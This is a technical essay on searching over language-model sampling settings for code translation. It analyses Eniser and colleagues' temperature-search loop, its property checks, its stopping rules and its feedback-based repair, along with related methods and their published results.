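**The seed** is the number that starts the random number generator. Changing it gives another draw from the same distribution, so searching over seeds is the same as sampling repeatedly at a fixed temperature. Reusing a seed makes a run repeatable in principle, but in practice this can require special software. Chan and Cotterell needed it to get the same output from the same seed when the server was handling several requests at once.

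The prompt can change the output more unpredictably than any of these. In one task from Döderlein et al., Copilot was asked for the largest even number in a range, but its program returned the smallest. Adding the sentence "Write a quick algorithm to solve this problem", which contains no new information, made the program correct. Then removing the worked examples from the prompt made it wrong again.

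The choice of worked examples also mattered in Austin and colleagues' experiments. The model solved 59.6% of the tasks with the best set of examples, and 66.4% with at least one of the sets. As with Wu and colleagues' totals, some of this gain must come from the extra samples, because each set added 80 new attempts. In Bitan and colleagues' experiments, adding one or two worked translations barely changed the compilation rate, and adding three lowered it.

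**Reasoning effort** controls how much work a model does on a problem before it answers. It is not a setting for randomness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. A search will soon have tried all five, but it can still repeat the prompt at each level.

### Which models still accept a temperature

Anthropic has removed the temperature setting in stages. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes* for August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted either temperature or top-p, but not both in one request. AWS's *Request and Response* documentation gives the same rule for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any temperature other than the default.

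The same request can behave differently through an intermediary. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour for Claude Sonnet 5 and adds that the request still succeeds. The log of a search would then show a different temperature for each attempt, although every attempt was another draw at the same setting. If one passed, the user might attribute the success to a temperature that the model never used.

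According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool that gives programmers one interface to many models, users cannot set the temperature of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra while reasoning is on, as with the GPT-5 reasoning models. OpenAI lists no effort level that turns reasoning off for Astra, so its temperature appears to be fixed in practice.

People who run an open-weight model themselves don't face these limits, because temperature is part of the sampling software rather than the model. Wu and colleagues could use thirteen temperatures because they ran Qwen3 on their own cluster.

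If the temperature is fixed, a search can still repeat or reword the prompt, swap the worked examples, change the effort level or move to another model. When translating code, it can also rename the variables in the original program, translate the renamed version and then change the names back. This gives the model a different prompt for a program that does the same thing, so the search can still check the result against the original program's return values.

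## The search loop and what its first test showed

Whichever setting a search varies, it has to score each output, remember the best one so far and decide when to stop. Eniser and colleagues set this out in 29 lines of pseudocode, which they call Algorithm 1. Here is the same loop in Python, with longer names:

```python
def search(properties, program, search_budget, test_budget, params):
    fewest_violated = infinity
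    fewest_total = infinity
    best = None
    while search_budget > 0:
        violated = 0
        total = 0
        for prop in properties:
            v, translation = test(prop, program, test_budget, params)
            total += v
            if v > 0:
                violated += 1
        if violated == 0:
            return translation
        if (violated < fewest_violated or
                (violated == fewest_violated and total < fewest_total)):
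            fewest_violated = violated
            fewest_total = total
            best = translation
        params = mutate(params)
        search_budget -= 1
    return best
```

The caller supplies the properties, the program to translate, the two budgets and the starting parameters. In the published experiment, temperature is the only parameter that changes.

Each pass through the `while` loop tries one setting. The `test` function runs the model at that setting, checks one property as many times as the test budget allows, and returns the number of violations together with the translation of the user's program. The loop counts the violations over all the properties (`total`) and the properties with at least one violation (`violated`). With 24 properties and a test budget of 50, `violated` can range from 0 to 24 and `total` from 0 to 1,200.

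`test` returns a translation for every property, and the loop uses the last one. This is safe only because the cache returns the same translation every time for a given setting.

If no property failed, the function returns the translation immediately without using the rest of the budget. Otherwise it compares the two counts with the best so far. The comparison is lexicographic, so the translation with fewer violated properties ranks higher, and the total number of failed tests only breaks ties. A translation that fails all 50 tests of one property therefore ranks above one that fails a single test of each of two properties. Both records start at infinity, so the first translation always becomes the best so far. A later translation replaces the best only if it ranks strictly higher.

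The loop then changes the temperature and reduces the search budget by one. When the budget reaches zero, the function returns the best translation it has seen. It doesn't return the counts, so the caller can't tell whether the program passed everything or was only the best of those tried. Returning the counts as well would fix this.

### Three iterations on `largest`

Suppose a user wants a Python version of `largest`, the search budget is three, and the test inputs include the empty list. The model translates most of the variants faithfully, but at the two lower temperatures it translates the user's own function into the `a[0]` version. At the third, it produces the correct one-line version, `return max(a, default=-2147483648)`. The temperatures and totals are made up.

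| Iteration | Temperature | Translation | Violated properties | Total violations | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | `a[0]` | 4 | 160 | Saves it as the first result |
| 2 | 0.19 | `a[0]` | 4 | 120 | Saves it, because the total is lower |
| 3 | 0.24 | `max(...)` | 10 | 430 | Discards it |

The budget is now zero, so the search returns the `a[0]` translation and throws away the one that works.

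The correct translation scores worse than the `a[0]` translation because every violated property counts the same. It contains no loop or conditional, so it fails ten properties, the loop count and the conditional count against each of the five kinds of variant. The `a[0]` translation fails only the four properties about return values. Of the 24 search properties, 15 concern the form of the code (its parameters, conditionals and loops), so a correct translation in a different style can score worse than a wrong one in the original style. A user can prevent this by dropping those 15 properties or by changing the comparison so that compilation and return values come first.

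In the second iteration, the translation's total fell from 160 to 120 even though the translation did not change. The new temperature also applies to the variants, and in this example the model mistranslated more of them, so fewer tests could find faults in the user's program. The loop treats a lower total as progress whether the translation improved or the variants got worse.

### How the temperature moves

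The search begins at a temperature of 0.1. After each iteration it adds to the temperature a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1), so the first step leaves the temperature between 0 and 0.2 about two-thirds of the time.

Eniser and colleagues describe this as essentially "stochastic hill climbing". In hill climbing, each new attempt starts from the best setting found so far, and a change that makes things worse is undone. The printed algorithm, however, saves the best translation but not the temperature that produced it, and `mutate` always starts from the current temperature, even if it did badly. If the temperature drifts up to 0.6 and the translations get much worse, the next attempt still starts from 0.6. This is closer to a random walk, because the algorithm uses the scores to choose which translation to keep but not which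 temperature to try next.

Real hill climbing would take one more variable, but it might not work better. Suppose the first translation violates two properties and no temperature near 0.1 does better. A hill climber would keep drawing temperatures around 0.1, and only about one in 44 would be above 0.3. A random walk spreads out, so after 19 steps its standard deviation is 0.44 and roughly a third of walks would be above 0.3. Since a model at a very low temperature tends to repeat its mistakes, the random walk may be useful, even if it was unintended.

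Starting so near zero also risks making the temperature negative. A first step of −0.1 or lower, which happens about 16% of the time, takes the temperature to zero or below. An unconstrained walk through all 20 settings would go below zero at some point in roughly 70% of searches. A negative temperature would make the lowest-scoring tokens the most likely, because dividing the scores by a negative number reverses their order.

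An implementation must therefore do something about negative values, and the choice affects the search:

- It can replace them with zero, which means greedy decoding. Half of all steps from zero are negative too, so the search would often stay there and get the same translation again.
- It can draw again until the value is positive, which pushes the temperature upwards over time.
- It can drop the minus sign, so that −0.05 becomes 0.05.

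The paper does not say which rule it used. Enişer's doctoral dissertation, *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (2025), reprints the algorithm and the mutation step but does not state the rule either. Someone trying to reproduce the results would have to look for it in the public implementation.

### The experiment on 100 programs

Eniser and colleagues tested the search on 100 programs picked at random from their benchmark. They translated each program from Java into Python with both TransCoder and DOBF. They checked the 24 search properties with a search budget of 20 and a test budget of 50, keeping both budgets small to save running time.

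| | TransCoder, first setting | TransCoder, after the search | DOBF, first setting | DOBF, after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with no violations | 66 | 84 | 71 | 83 |
| Violated properties, all programs together | 78 | 35 | 100 | 63 |
| Violated properties per failing program | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

The number of violated properties fell by 55% for TransCoder and 37% for DOBF. The last row, which follows from the other two, barely changed. Programs that still failed after 20 settings violated about as many properties as the failing programs had at the start, so most of the gain seems to have come from programs that went from some violations to none. The fallback of keeping the least bad translation may have added little. But the programs still failing at the end could have been the worst ones from the beginning, in which case they may have improved somewhat.

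Violations of the compilation and return-value properties fell the most, which is encouraging because these properties matter more to a user than the form of the code. They also made up most of the violations at the start, so the search had more of them to remove.

The number of passing programs could not fall, because the search stops working on a program once it passes. Even a change of settings that had no effect on translation quality would produce a rising curve if results varied between attempts.

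A program can go from failing to passing in at least three ways. The model may produce a better translation, which is what the user wants. It may produce an equally bad translation but also mistranslate the variants, so that the properties pass vacuously. Or the random tests may miss a fault they caught before. If one variant in 50 exposes a fault, 50 random variants will all miss it 36% of the time. The published counts don't separate these cases.

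### How many passing translations were right?

The experiment measured success with the same 24 properties that guided the search. It had no held-out check (a test the search never used). The obvious candidates were the single-run compilation and return-values properties, which the harness could already check. The dissertation doesn't add a held-out check either.

The earlier tests of the same models give a rough substitute. The 500 tests of each single-run property used the same benchmark, languages and starting temperature as the search. With TransCoder, 103 translations failed to parse and 211 parsed but returned wrong values. That leaves 186 of 500, or 37%, that broke neither property. Eniser and colleagues do not report this figure, which is calculated here from their counts.

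| Java to Python, temperature 0.1 | TransCoder | DOBF |
|---|---|---|
| Did not parse (500 tests) | 21% | 17% |
| Parsed but returned wrong values (500 tests) | 42% | 47% |
| Broke neither property (by subtraction) | 37% | 36% |
| Passed all 24 search properties at the first setting (100 programs) | 66% | 71% |

If the 100 programs were typical of the benchmark, about 37 of TransCoder's first translations parsed and returned the right values. Even if all 37 were among the 66 that passed, at least 29 of the passing translations (44%) would have been wrong before the search changed anything. For DOBF, the same calculation gives at least 35 wrong translations out of 71, or about half.

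The exact numbers are uncertain because the samples differ, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 29 points. If the true share is 37%, a random sample of 100 programs will usually land within about 10 points of it. The 15 properties about the form of the code can't explain the gap either, since extra properties only make it harder to pass. The likely reason is the conditional form of the search properties, which lets a program with a mistake pass when the model makes the same mistake in the variants.

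The 37% is probably slightly too high because the counts leave out duplicate violations. If the harness picked some programs twice, the real share is lower.

The accuracy figures for TransCoder also support this. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model and the benchmark. With greedy decoding, 35.0% of TransCoder's translations from Java to Python gave the right output on every test, which is close to 37%. Another 31.8% stopped with an error (including code that didn't parse), 15.6% gave the wrong output, and 17.7% timed out.

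TransCoder did better in a later evaluation, reported in *Summarize and Generate to Back-translate* (2022), where it translated 218 of 464 functions (47%) correctly with greedy decoding. Most of the difference is in the timeouts, which fell from about 82 in the original evaluation to 4. The cause might be a different time limit or model version. A version that Lachaux and colleagues trained on code without comments scored 46.4%. But even at 47%, at least 19 of the 66 passing translations would have been wrong.

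All these figures depend on the test inputs, and Lachaux and colleagues gave each function only ten random ones. They took the programs from GeeksforGeeks, a site with programming exercises, although Eniser and colleagues describe them as LeetCode solutions. When a function takes a list of integers, the numbers come from 0 to 100, from −100 to 100, or only from 0 and 1. A translation of `largest` that starts with `best = 0` fails on a non-empty list only if every number is negative, which happens about once in 1,000 lists of ten random numbers between −100 and 100. Unless the inputs included an empty list, this translation would almost certainly count as correct.

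### The programs that never got searched

The early return makes these wrong passes more harmful, because a program whose first translation passes gets no further attempts. The search therefore retried only 34 of the 100 TransCoder programs. If the estimate above is right, about 63 needed another attempt, so at least 29 kept a wrong translation because it satisfied the properties. A larger search budget would not have helped those programs.

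For the 34 programs searched, replacing the translation usually carried little risk. A translation that violated a compilation or return-values property definitely had a fault, so replacing it could hardly make things worse. The violation also meant that the model was able to translate nearly the same program, which is a good reason to expect that another attempt might succeed. Replacing a translation that violated only properties about form was riskier, because it may have been correct all along.

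How many of the final 84 were right is harder to estimate, because nobody has published direct tests of translations that came out of the search. The best available comparison comes from beam search. Lachaux and colleagues counted how often at least one of TransCoder's candidate translations from Java to Python was correct:

| Candidates | At least one correct |
|---|---|
| 1 (greedy decoding) | 35.0% |
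| 5 | 60.0% |
| 10 | 64.4% |
| 25 | 68.7% |

These figures measure coverage. If 20 temperatures did about as well as 25 beam candidates, no selection method could have found more than about 69 correct translations, and at least 15 of the 84 would be wrong. The number of wrong translations is probably higher, because the search takes the first translation that passes and many programs never had a second attempt. This is only a rough estimate, since random sampling and beam search produce different candidates.

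### Would plain resampling have done as well?

The coverage figures also support the basic idea of the search, because TransCoder often produced a correct translation that was not its first choice. In tests by Lachaux and colleagues, the most probable of ten candidates was correct for 49.0% of functions, while at least one of the ten was correct for 64.4%. They suggested that compiling the candidates, or running unit tests made from the original function, would be a better way to choose than comparing probabilities. The search by Eniser and colleagues is a version of this that uses property checks to choose.

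Some of the corrections were tiny. In one example, a C++ function returns the average of two integers as `(a + b) / 2`, which drops any remainder. The greedy Python translation copied the expression unchanged, but `/` keeps the fraction in Python, so the average of 3 and 4 comes out as 3.5 instead of 3. Beam search found a version with `//`, which drops the remainder as C++ does. In another example, the greedy translation of a palindrome check left out the two steps that move the program along the string, so it could loop forever. Neither mistake changes the number of parameters, loops or conditionals, and both faulty translations parse, so only running the code would reveal the mistakes.

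But these gains came from looking at more candidates at the same temperature. Going from one candidate to five raised coverage by 25 points. So the improvement from 66 to 84 passing programs might have nothing to do with changing the temperature. Eniser and colleagues could have tested this by running the same loop with the mutation switched off, keeping the 100 programs, the properties and the budgets. The cache would have to treat each attempt as new. A run at the starting temperature of 0.1 would show how much repetition alone achieves. Another at a moderate temperature, such as 0.5, would show whether 0.1 was a poor place to start.

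A fair comparison would also count how many final translations pass the two single-run properties, since a method could do better on the search properties by producing more variants that fail. It would also repeat each search several times, because both the temperatures and the tests are random. Eniser and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it isn't clear how much repetition would change the difference between 84 for TransCoder and 83 for DOBF, or even the gains of 18 and 12 programs.

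Another limit is that the programs are short, self-contained functions, about 100 tokens long on average. *The test set for the TransCoder system* (2020) notes that the model's accuracy is unknown for language features that the benchmark doesn't contain. The same is true of the search, since its 100 programs come from that benchmark. The search could fail on a class that depends on other files, or on a function that mainly prints its results, and this test wouldn't show it. Lachaux and colleagues removed functions that mainly print or write to a file because their tests compare return values and changes to the inputs.

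## Search budgets and stopping rules

The search budget limits the settings tried for one program, and the test budget limits the tests of each property at each setting. With the budgets and the 24 properties that Eniser and colleagues used, one program needs at most

20 settings × 24 properties × 50 tests = 24,000 tests.

If a user raises the search budget without adding tests, more programs will pass because each has more settings to try, but the user will have no better reason to trust them. Adding tests can catch more faulty translations, so fewer programs pass, but each pass is stronger evidence that the translation is correct.

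The number of tests differs from the number of model queries, which usually use most of the budget. Each test of a search property needs a translation of the user's program and a translation of one variant. The program's translation is already cached, so one setting needs at most 1,201 queries, one for the program and one for each of 1,200 variants. It needs fewer if the harness generates the same variant twice. With only the two single-run properties, which need no variants, each setting needs one query. The queries for one setting of the full search could therefore be used for up to 1,200 plain reruns instead.

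Search time also depends on the model. When Eniser and colleagues tested whole models, checking one property took an average of 1.3 seconds with DOBF, the fastest, and 42.9 seconds with StarCoder, the slowest. At those speeds, the 480 checks in a full search (20 × 24) would take about ten minutes with DOBF and nearly six hours with StarCoder. The search should be faster than that because it runs fewer tests per property.

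The loop finishes all 1,200 tests at a setting even if the first one fails, because it uses the counts to rank failing translations. A user who only wants a passing translation could avoid some of these tests by skipping to the next setting at the first violation. That would leave no ranking to fall back on when nothing passes, but the ranking seems to have added little in the published experiment.

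### Where the iterations went

A search can end because an output passes, because the budget runs out, or because a rule predicts that further attempts aren't worthwhile. The published algorithm has no such predictive rule, but its average run lengths give a rough idea of how much one might save.

Over 100 programs, the search tried an average of 4.5 settings per program with TransCoder (450 in total) and 4.7 with DOBF (470 in total). Each program used between one setting, if it passed on the first try, and 20, if it never passed.

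| | TransCoder programs | TransCoder settings | DOBF programs | DOBF settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed at the first setting | 66 | 66 | 71 | 71 |
| Passed at a later setting | 18 | 64 | 12 | 59 |
| Never passed | 16 | 320 | 17 | 340 |
| Total | 100 | 450 | 100 | 470 |

With TransCoder, 71% of the settings went to the 16 programs that never passed. The 18 programs that failed with the first setting but passed with a later one needed an average of only 3.6 settings each, including the first.

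This arithmetic assumes that the averages cover all 100 programs, which is very likely. They can't cover only the 34 programs that failed at first, because those would then have used 153 settings in total (34 × 4.5), and the 16 that never passed used 320 by themselves. They probably don't cover only the 84 programs that passed either, because the 18 that passed after first failing would then have needed about 17 settings each, and Eniser and colleagues report significant improvements after about six.

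The table also shows that the programs were not equally difficult. If every attempt passes independently with probability p, the number of attempts up to the first pass follows a geometric distribution, and the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. With TransCoder, 66% of programs passed at the first setting. If every program had that chance at every setting, the probability of failing at all 20 would be 0.34^20, or about 4 in ten billion. None of the 100 programs would be expected to fail at every setting, but 16 did.

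Of the 34 programs that failed at first, some passed quickly when the search tried again, while others were close to unsolvable by rerunning. If all 34 had been equally hard, each setting would have needed a pass rate of about 4% to leave 16 of them failing after 19 more settings. The passes would then have arrived after nine further settings on average, but they arrived after 2.6.

### When to give up

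Suppose 18 of the 34 programs have a 39% chance of passing at each further setting (18 passes in 46 further settings) and the other 16 never pass. Each failure then makes it more likely that a program is one of the 16.

| Settings failed so far | Chance that the program can still pass | Chance that the next setting passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 21% |
| 3 | 29% | 12% |
| 6 | 9% | 3% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% |

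Under these assumptions, a search budget of six would have tried about 220 settings instead of 450 and lost one or two of the 84 passes. The user could put the saved effort into other programs or into a different approach to the difficult ones.

The table probably understates the chance of a late pass, since real programs don't fall into two distinct groups. A program that passes 5% of the time would look unsolvable for a while. "Unsolvable" also applies only to this model, these properties and the temperatures the search tried. Some of these programs may have had correct translations that failed only the properties about form.

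Other tasks also have problems that rerunning doesn't solve. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) sampled 32 answers to each of 40,000 arithmetic puzzles from a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. For 17% of the puzzles, none of the 32 answers was right. The model solved 30% of those puzzles when given reasoning written by a second model. The second model had seen the answers, so this method can't be used on new problems, but the result shows that different information can help when repeated sampling has failed.

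### Pandora's box

The economist Martin Weitzman studied the general question of when to stop searching in the 1970s. In his Pandora's box problem, a player faces closed boxes that contain prizes of unknown value. Opening a box has a cost, and the player can stop at any time and keep the best prize found so far. If all the boxes cost the same amount c and have the same known distribution of prizes, the best strategy is to open boxes until one contains a prize worth at least τ, where τ satisfies

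E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c.

Here v is the value of the next prize and E means the average. The left side is the average improvement from opening one more box when the player already holds a prize worth τ. A worse prize counts as zero improvement, because the player can keep the old one. Opening another box is worth more than it costs only when the prize in hand is worth less than τ. The number of boxes already opened doesn't matter, because the money spent on them is gone and the next box has the same odds as the first.

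For example, suppose prizes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each box costs 0.02. A new prize beats 0.8 one time in five, and when it does, it is better by 0.1 on average. The average improvement from opening another box is therefore 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which equals the cost, so τ is 0.8. On average, the player opens five boxes and ends up with a prize of 0.9, or 0.8 after costs. If the player had to choose the number of boxes in advance, the best choice would be six, for an average prize of 0.857, or 0.737 after costs. Deciding after each box gives a better result with fewer boxes on average because the player can stop after a good draw and continue after bad ones.

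Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) applied this to language models in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*. Each generated answer is a box, and the prize is its score from a reward model, which is trained to predict how much people would like an answer. The distribution of scores for a new prompt is unknown, so the algorithm has to learn it while sampling.

A few unlucky draws can distort the estimated threshold. If prizes follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, the threshold is τ = μ ln(μ/c), where c is the cost of a draw. With a mean of 1 and a cost of 0.05, the threshold is 3.0. If the first few prizes suggest a mean of 0.5, the estimated threshold is only 1.15, and the player stops far too soon. To guard against this, Kalayci and colleagues use an upper confidence bound, a deliberately high estimate of τ that falls as more prizes are observed.

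Scores also aren't comparable across prompts, so the algorithm compares each answer's score with an estimate of the 99th percentile of scores for that prompt. An answer at or above that level gets an acceptance rate of 1, and an answer one point below it gets 0.54. The user can set a target acceptance rate instead of a penalty for each sample.

Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 prompts with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. They generated 960 answers for each combination and replayed them in 100 random orders. For target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, the algorithm needed 15% to 35% fewer answers than fixed sampling needed to reach the same average rate, with the largest savings at the strictest targets. When both used the same number of samples, the algorithm's best answer beat the one from fixed sampling slightly more than half the time,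 and over 54% of the time for most cost settings.

*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes a Bayesian approach, assuming that the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. The method starts with three answers, updates its estimates after each new one, and uses a precomputed table to look up the expected value of continuing. It stops sooner when the best answer is far above the estimated mean, and so hard to beat, or when the spread is small, because new answers will then probably be much like the old ones. It can therefore give up on a prompt whose answers are all about equally bad. It generates at most 32 answers per prompt.

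The table shows results on mathematics problems with one of the two reward models.

| Model | Accuracy, best of 32 | Accuracy, BEACON | Average samples, BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

Wan and colleagues measure their savings of 51% to 84% against a fixed 32 samples, even if fewer would have done nearly as well. Kalayci and colleagues report much smaller savings, but they use a tougher baseline, the smallest fixed number of samples that reaches the same quality.

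Waiting for each score before generating the next answer also takes time. When Wan and colleagues generated answers in batches of four, LLaMA ran 2.3 times as fast but used 17.2 samples on average instead of 15.8.

### When the score is a count of violations

Unlike a reward, a count of violations has a best possible value, zero, so the search should stop at the first output that passes, as the published loop does. It is harder to decide how long to continue if no output passes.

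Suppose only a passing translation has any value. If the next attempt passes with probability p and a pass is worth V, the attempt is worth making when p × V is greater than its cost. If p were known and never changed, the user would either not start or continue until an attempt passed. Stopping after some failures makes sense only because failures are evidence that p is low. If a pass is worth 20 times the cost of an attempt, the next attempt is worth making only if its chance of passing is above 5%. In the two-group model of TransCoder's programs, that chance is 5.2% after five failures and 3.4% after six, so the search should stop after six failures.

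The answer depends heavily on what the user assumes at the start. Wan and colleagues mention a beta-binomial version of their method, which is a standard way to estimate an unknown pass rate from successes and failures. If every pass rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the estimated chance of a pass after n failures is 1/(n + 2), which is 12.5% after six failures and 5% after 18. The estimate declines slowly because the model doesn't include a group of programs that never pass. Someone translating many functions can estimate the size of that group from the first few dozen.

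BEACON's normal distribution fits violation counts poorly. At a temperature of 0.1, a model may well return the same translation three times. If the counts are also the same, the estimated spread is zero and more sampling looks worthless, although a higher temperature might produce something new. Changing the temperature also changes the distribution that the attempts come from. Weitzman's full solution covers this case by giving each type of box its own threshold and opening the box with the highest threshold first. Using it would require knowing how well each temperature works for the program in question, which the search is meant to determine.

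The user must also decide whether a partial improvement is worth anything. A translation that violates two properties instead of four may save a programmer some repair work, but both translations are useless to someone who needs code that runs without changes.

Stopping at the first acceptable output saves samples, but it doesn't make the verifier more accurate. Korman returned the first answer whose verifier score exceeded a threshold. On arithmetic puzzles whose 32 sampled answers included both right and wrong ones, this rule needed about four draws and chose a right answer 96.2% of the time, compared with 96.9% when the verifier chose from all 32. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 75.2% and 76.5%. The rule saved about as many samples there, but the verifier was worse at recognising right answers. Stroebl and colleagues found that when wrong outputs often pass, the best number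 of attempts can be small even if attempts are free.

### Telling the model what failed

A blind rerun sends the model the same request again without using what the harness's checks just showed was wrong with the last output.

Sometimes the harness already has a better translation. Suppose the search property for return values fails on a variant of `largest` that renames `a` to `values`. This happens only if the variant's translation returned the right values, so the user could take that translation and change the name back. Algorithm 1 instead discards it and queries the model again.

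When there is no such translation, the next query can include the failure. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PGS*, describe a system called the Property-Generated Solver, which works as follows:

1. One model, the generator, writes a program from a description of the task.
2. A second model, the tester, derives properties from the description, such as "the output list must be sorted", and writes code to check them. The system discards any property that contradicts the task's public examples.
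3. The tester also produces 64 inputs, and the system runs the program on them.
4. If a property fails, the system selects the failing input with the fewest tokens. It sends the generator that input, the program's output and the violated property.
5. The generator revises the program. The cycle repeats up to five times.

The table shows the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved, as measured by hidden tests. Self-Debug is an earlier method in which a model corrects its own code, also with up to five revisions.

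| Model | First attempt | Self-Debug | Property-Generated Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 26.7% | 31.3% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 64.4% | 72.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

He, Chen and colleagues report that the solver made 1.4 to 1.6 times as many repairs as the best debugging methods. The advantage is smaller in some cases. With Claude Sonnet 4, the solver gained 12.4 points over the first attempt and Self-Debug gained 9.7, a ratio of 1.3.

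The main comparison doesn't include blind reruns with the same number of tokens, so it can't show how much of the gain came from having more attempts. A smaller experiment gives better evidence about the effect of feedback. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, 28.1% of first attempts were correct. After one revision, 32.0% were correct when the feedback gave a failing input and its expected output, and 36.2% when it described the same failure as a violated property. Both groups had one extra attempt, so the 4.2-point difference comes from the wording of the feedback. The rise from 28.1% to 32.0% could partly be the effect of trying again.

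Short counterexamples also worked better than long ones. On easy LiveCodeBench problems, feedback with the shortest failing input raised the success rate by an average of 13.2 points across three models, and feedback with the longest raised it by 9.1. For the `a[0]` translation of `largest`, the shortest counterexample is the empty list, which shows the mistake directly.

Feedback can help only if a check fails. With DeepSeek-R1-32B, 25.3% of the first programs ran but gave wrong answers. After the system added the property checks, half of these programs stopped with an explicit error. The other half gave wrong answers without violating any property, so they produced no feedback.

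### A counterexample in place of a score

Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, used counterexamples to improve programs that guide a planner. In a planning task, a computer looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, such as a new arrangement of stacked blocks. The language model writes a heuristic, a function that estimates how far each state is from the goal. A simple planner called a hill climber then always moves to a state with a lower estimate, and gets stuck if no move leads to one.

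To keep the hill climber from getting stuck, every state it can reach, other than the goal, must have a next state with a lower estimate. The checker stops at the first state where this fails and sends the model that state, its estimate and the estimates of its next states.

In one of their examples, block 1 is on block 2, block 3 is on block 4, and the goal is to swap the upper blocks. The first heuristic gave the starting state an estimate of 4, but picking up either block raised the estimate to 5, because the function accounted for the blocks being in each other's way only once the arm was holding one. The final version includes this conflict from the start, giving an estimate of 6, so picking up a block now counts as progress.

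Pereira and colleagues tested the method with Gemini 3.1 Pro on ten planning domains, three times each. It generated an average of 3.4 programs per run, about one-seventh of the 25 that the best earlier method always generates before keeping the one that solves the most training tasks. Checking took 10.75 minutes per domain, compared with 206 processor-hours reported for the earlier method. The new heuristics solved an average of 623 of the 900 test tasks, compared with 573 for the earlier ones, even though the earlier method used a more powerful planner that can back up when it gets stuck. With the hill climber, the earlier heuristics solved 430.

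Part of the reduction from 25 programs to 3.4 comes from the stopping rule. The new method stops at the first program that passes, while the earlier one generates all 25 even if the first is excellent. A fairer test of the counterexamples would rerun the model blindly and stop at the first heuristic with the same property.

Pereira and colleagues also ran their loop with less specific feedback, telling the model only which task its heuristic had failed to solve and how many states the planner had explored. With the resulting heuristics, the hill climber solved 412 tasks. This is strong evidence that the property-based loop helps, but it doesn't show how much the counterexamples contributed, because this version of the loop also dropped the property check. Passing that check didn't prove that a heuristic had the property, since a training task counted as passed if the check ran for more than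 30 seconds without finding a counterexample. Still, the property held up well on new tasks. In 2,700 test runs, the hill climber got stuck only once, and the other failures were timeouts.

### Checking unfinished programs

Some verifiers can find mistakes before the model has finished writing. Suppose a program has four parts and the model gets each part right half the time. A complete program is right once in 16 attempts, so if the model starts over after each failure, it writes 64 parts on average to produce a correct program. If a verifier can check each part as soon as the model writes it, the model can retry only that part, and it needs an average of two attempts per part, or eight in total.

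*VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) builds a tree of unfinished programs in Dafny or Coq, two languages in which a programmer can prove that code meets a formal specification. The system chooses a promising program, has the model extend it, and runs the verifier as soon as there is enough code to check. If the verifier rejects the extension, the system drops it, because no continuation can repair it. Otherwise the extension becomes a new branch. The system can also return to an earlier point and try a different continuation.

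One test compared tree search with sampling whole programs on 15 problems, using a version of CodeLlama with 34 billion parameters. With a limit of 5,000 generated tokens, tree search had a success rate over 30 percentage points higher. In Dafny its success rate was about four times as high, and in Coq sampling whole programs never succeeded within the limit. Counting tokens makes the comparison fair, because one round of tree search can take much more computation than generating one program. Four of the 15 problems went unsolved by any method within the limit.

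The same experiment included Reflexion, which shows the model the verifier's error messages and asks it to try again. Reflexion did worse than blind reruns. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that the model may have been bad at interpreting errors in rare languages or handling long prompts, or that it got stuck on one error when it should have started over. The model is old, and newer ones may use error messages better, but the result is a good reason to keep some blind reruns in the budget. The TransCoder figures suggest rerunning a few times first, since most of the programs that can pass do so quickly, and then sending a short counterexample for those that still fail.

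Tree search is less useful for a short function like `largest`, because the harness can't check return values until the function is complete. It is more promising for a long program made of separate functions that the harness can check one at a time.

Constrained sampling prevents some violations during generation. Before each draw, the sampler removes every token that would break a rule, such as the grammar of Python, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. After `for x in a`, it would not allow the line to end without a colon. About 21% of TransCoder's Python translations failed to parse in the single-run tests, and a complete grammar constraint would prevent those errors in any program that the model finishes. Constrained sampling requires control over the sampling step, which users of a hosted model may not have. It also can't ensure that the program returns the right values, because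 a line such as `best = a[0]` can be valid Python and still lead to a wrong result.

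## How selection against imperfect checks lets wrong outputs through

A wrong output can pass its checks for two reasons. One is a chance miss, where the properties cover the fault but none of the tests the harness ran exposed it. The other is a specification gap, where no test of those properties could expose the fault. Running more tests reduces chance misses but doesn't close specification gaps. A search makes both problems worse because it keeps producing outputs until one passes.

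### Chance misses

Suppose that 5% of all possible tests would reveal the fault in a translation. The translation passes 50 independent random tests with probability 0.95^50, or 7.7%, so the check is fairly good for a single translation. But if a search produces 20 independent translations, each with a fault that 5% of tests would reveal, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.077)^20, or about 80%. In that case, the search would report no violations, although every translation it produced was wrong.

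| Tests per output | One faulty output passes | At least one of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 80% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 11% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 0.07% |

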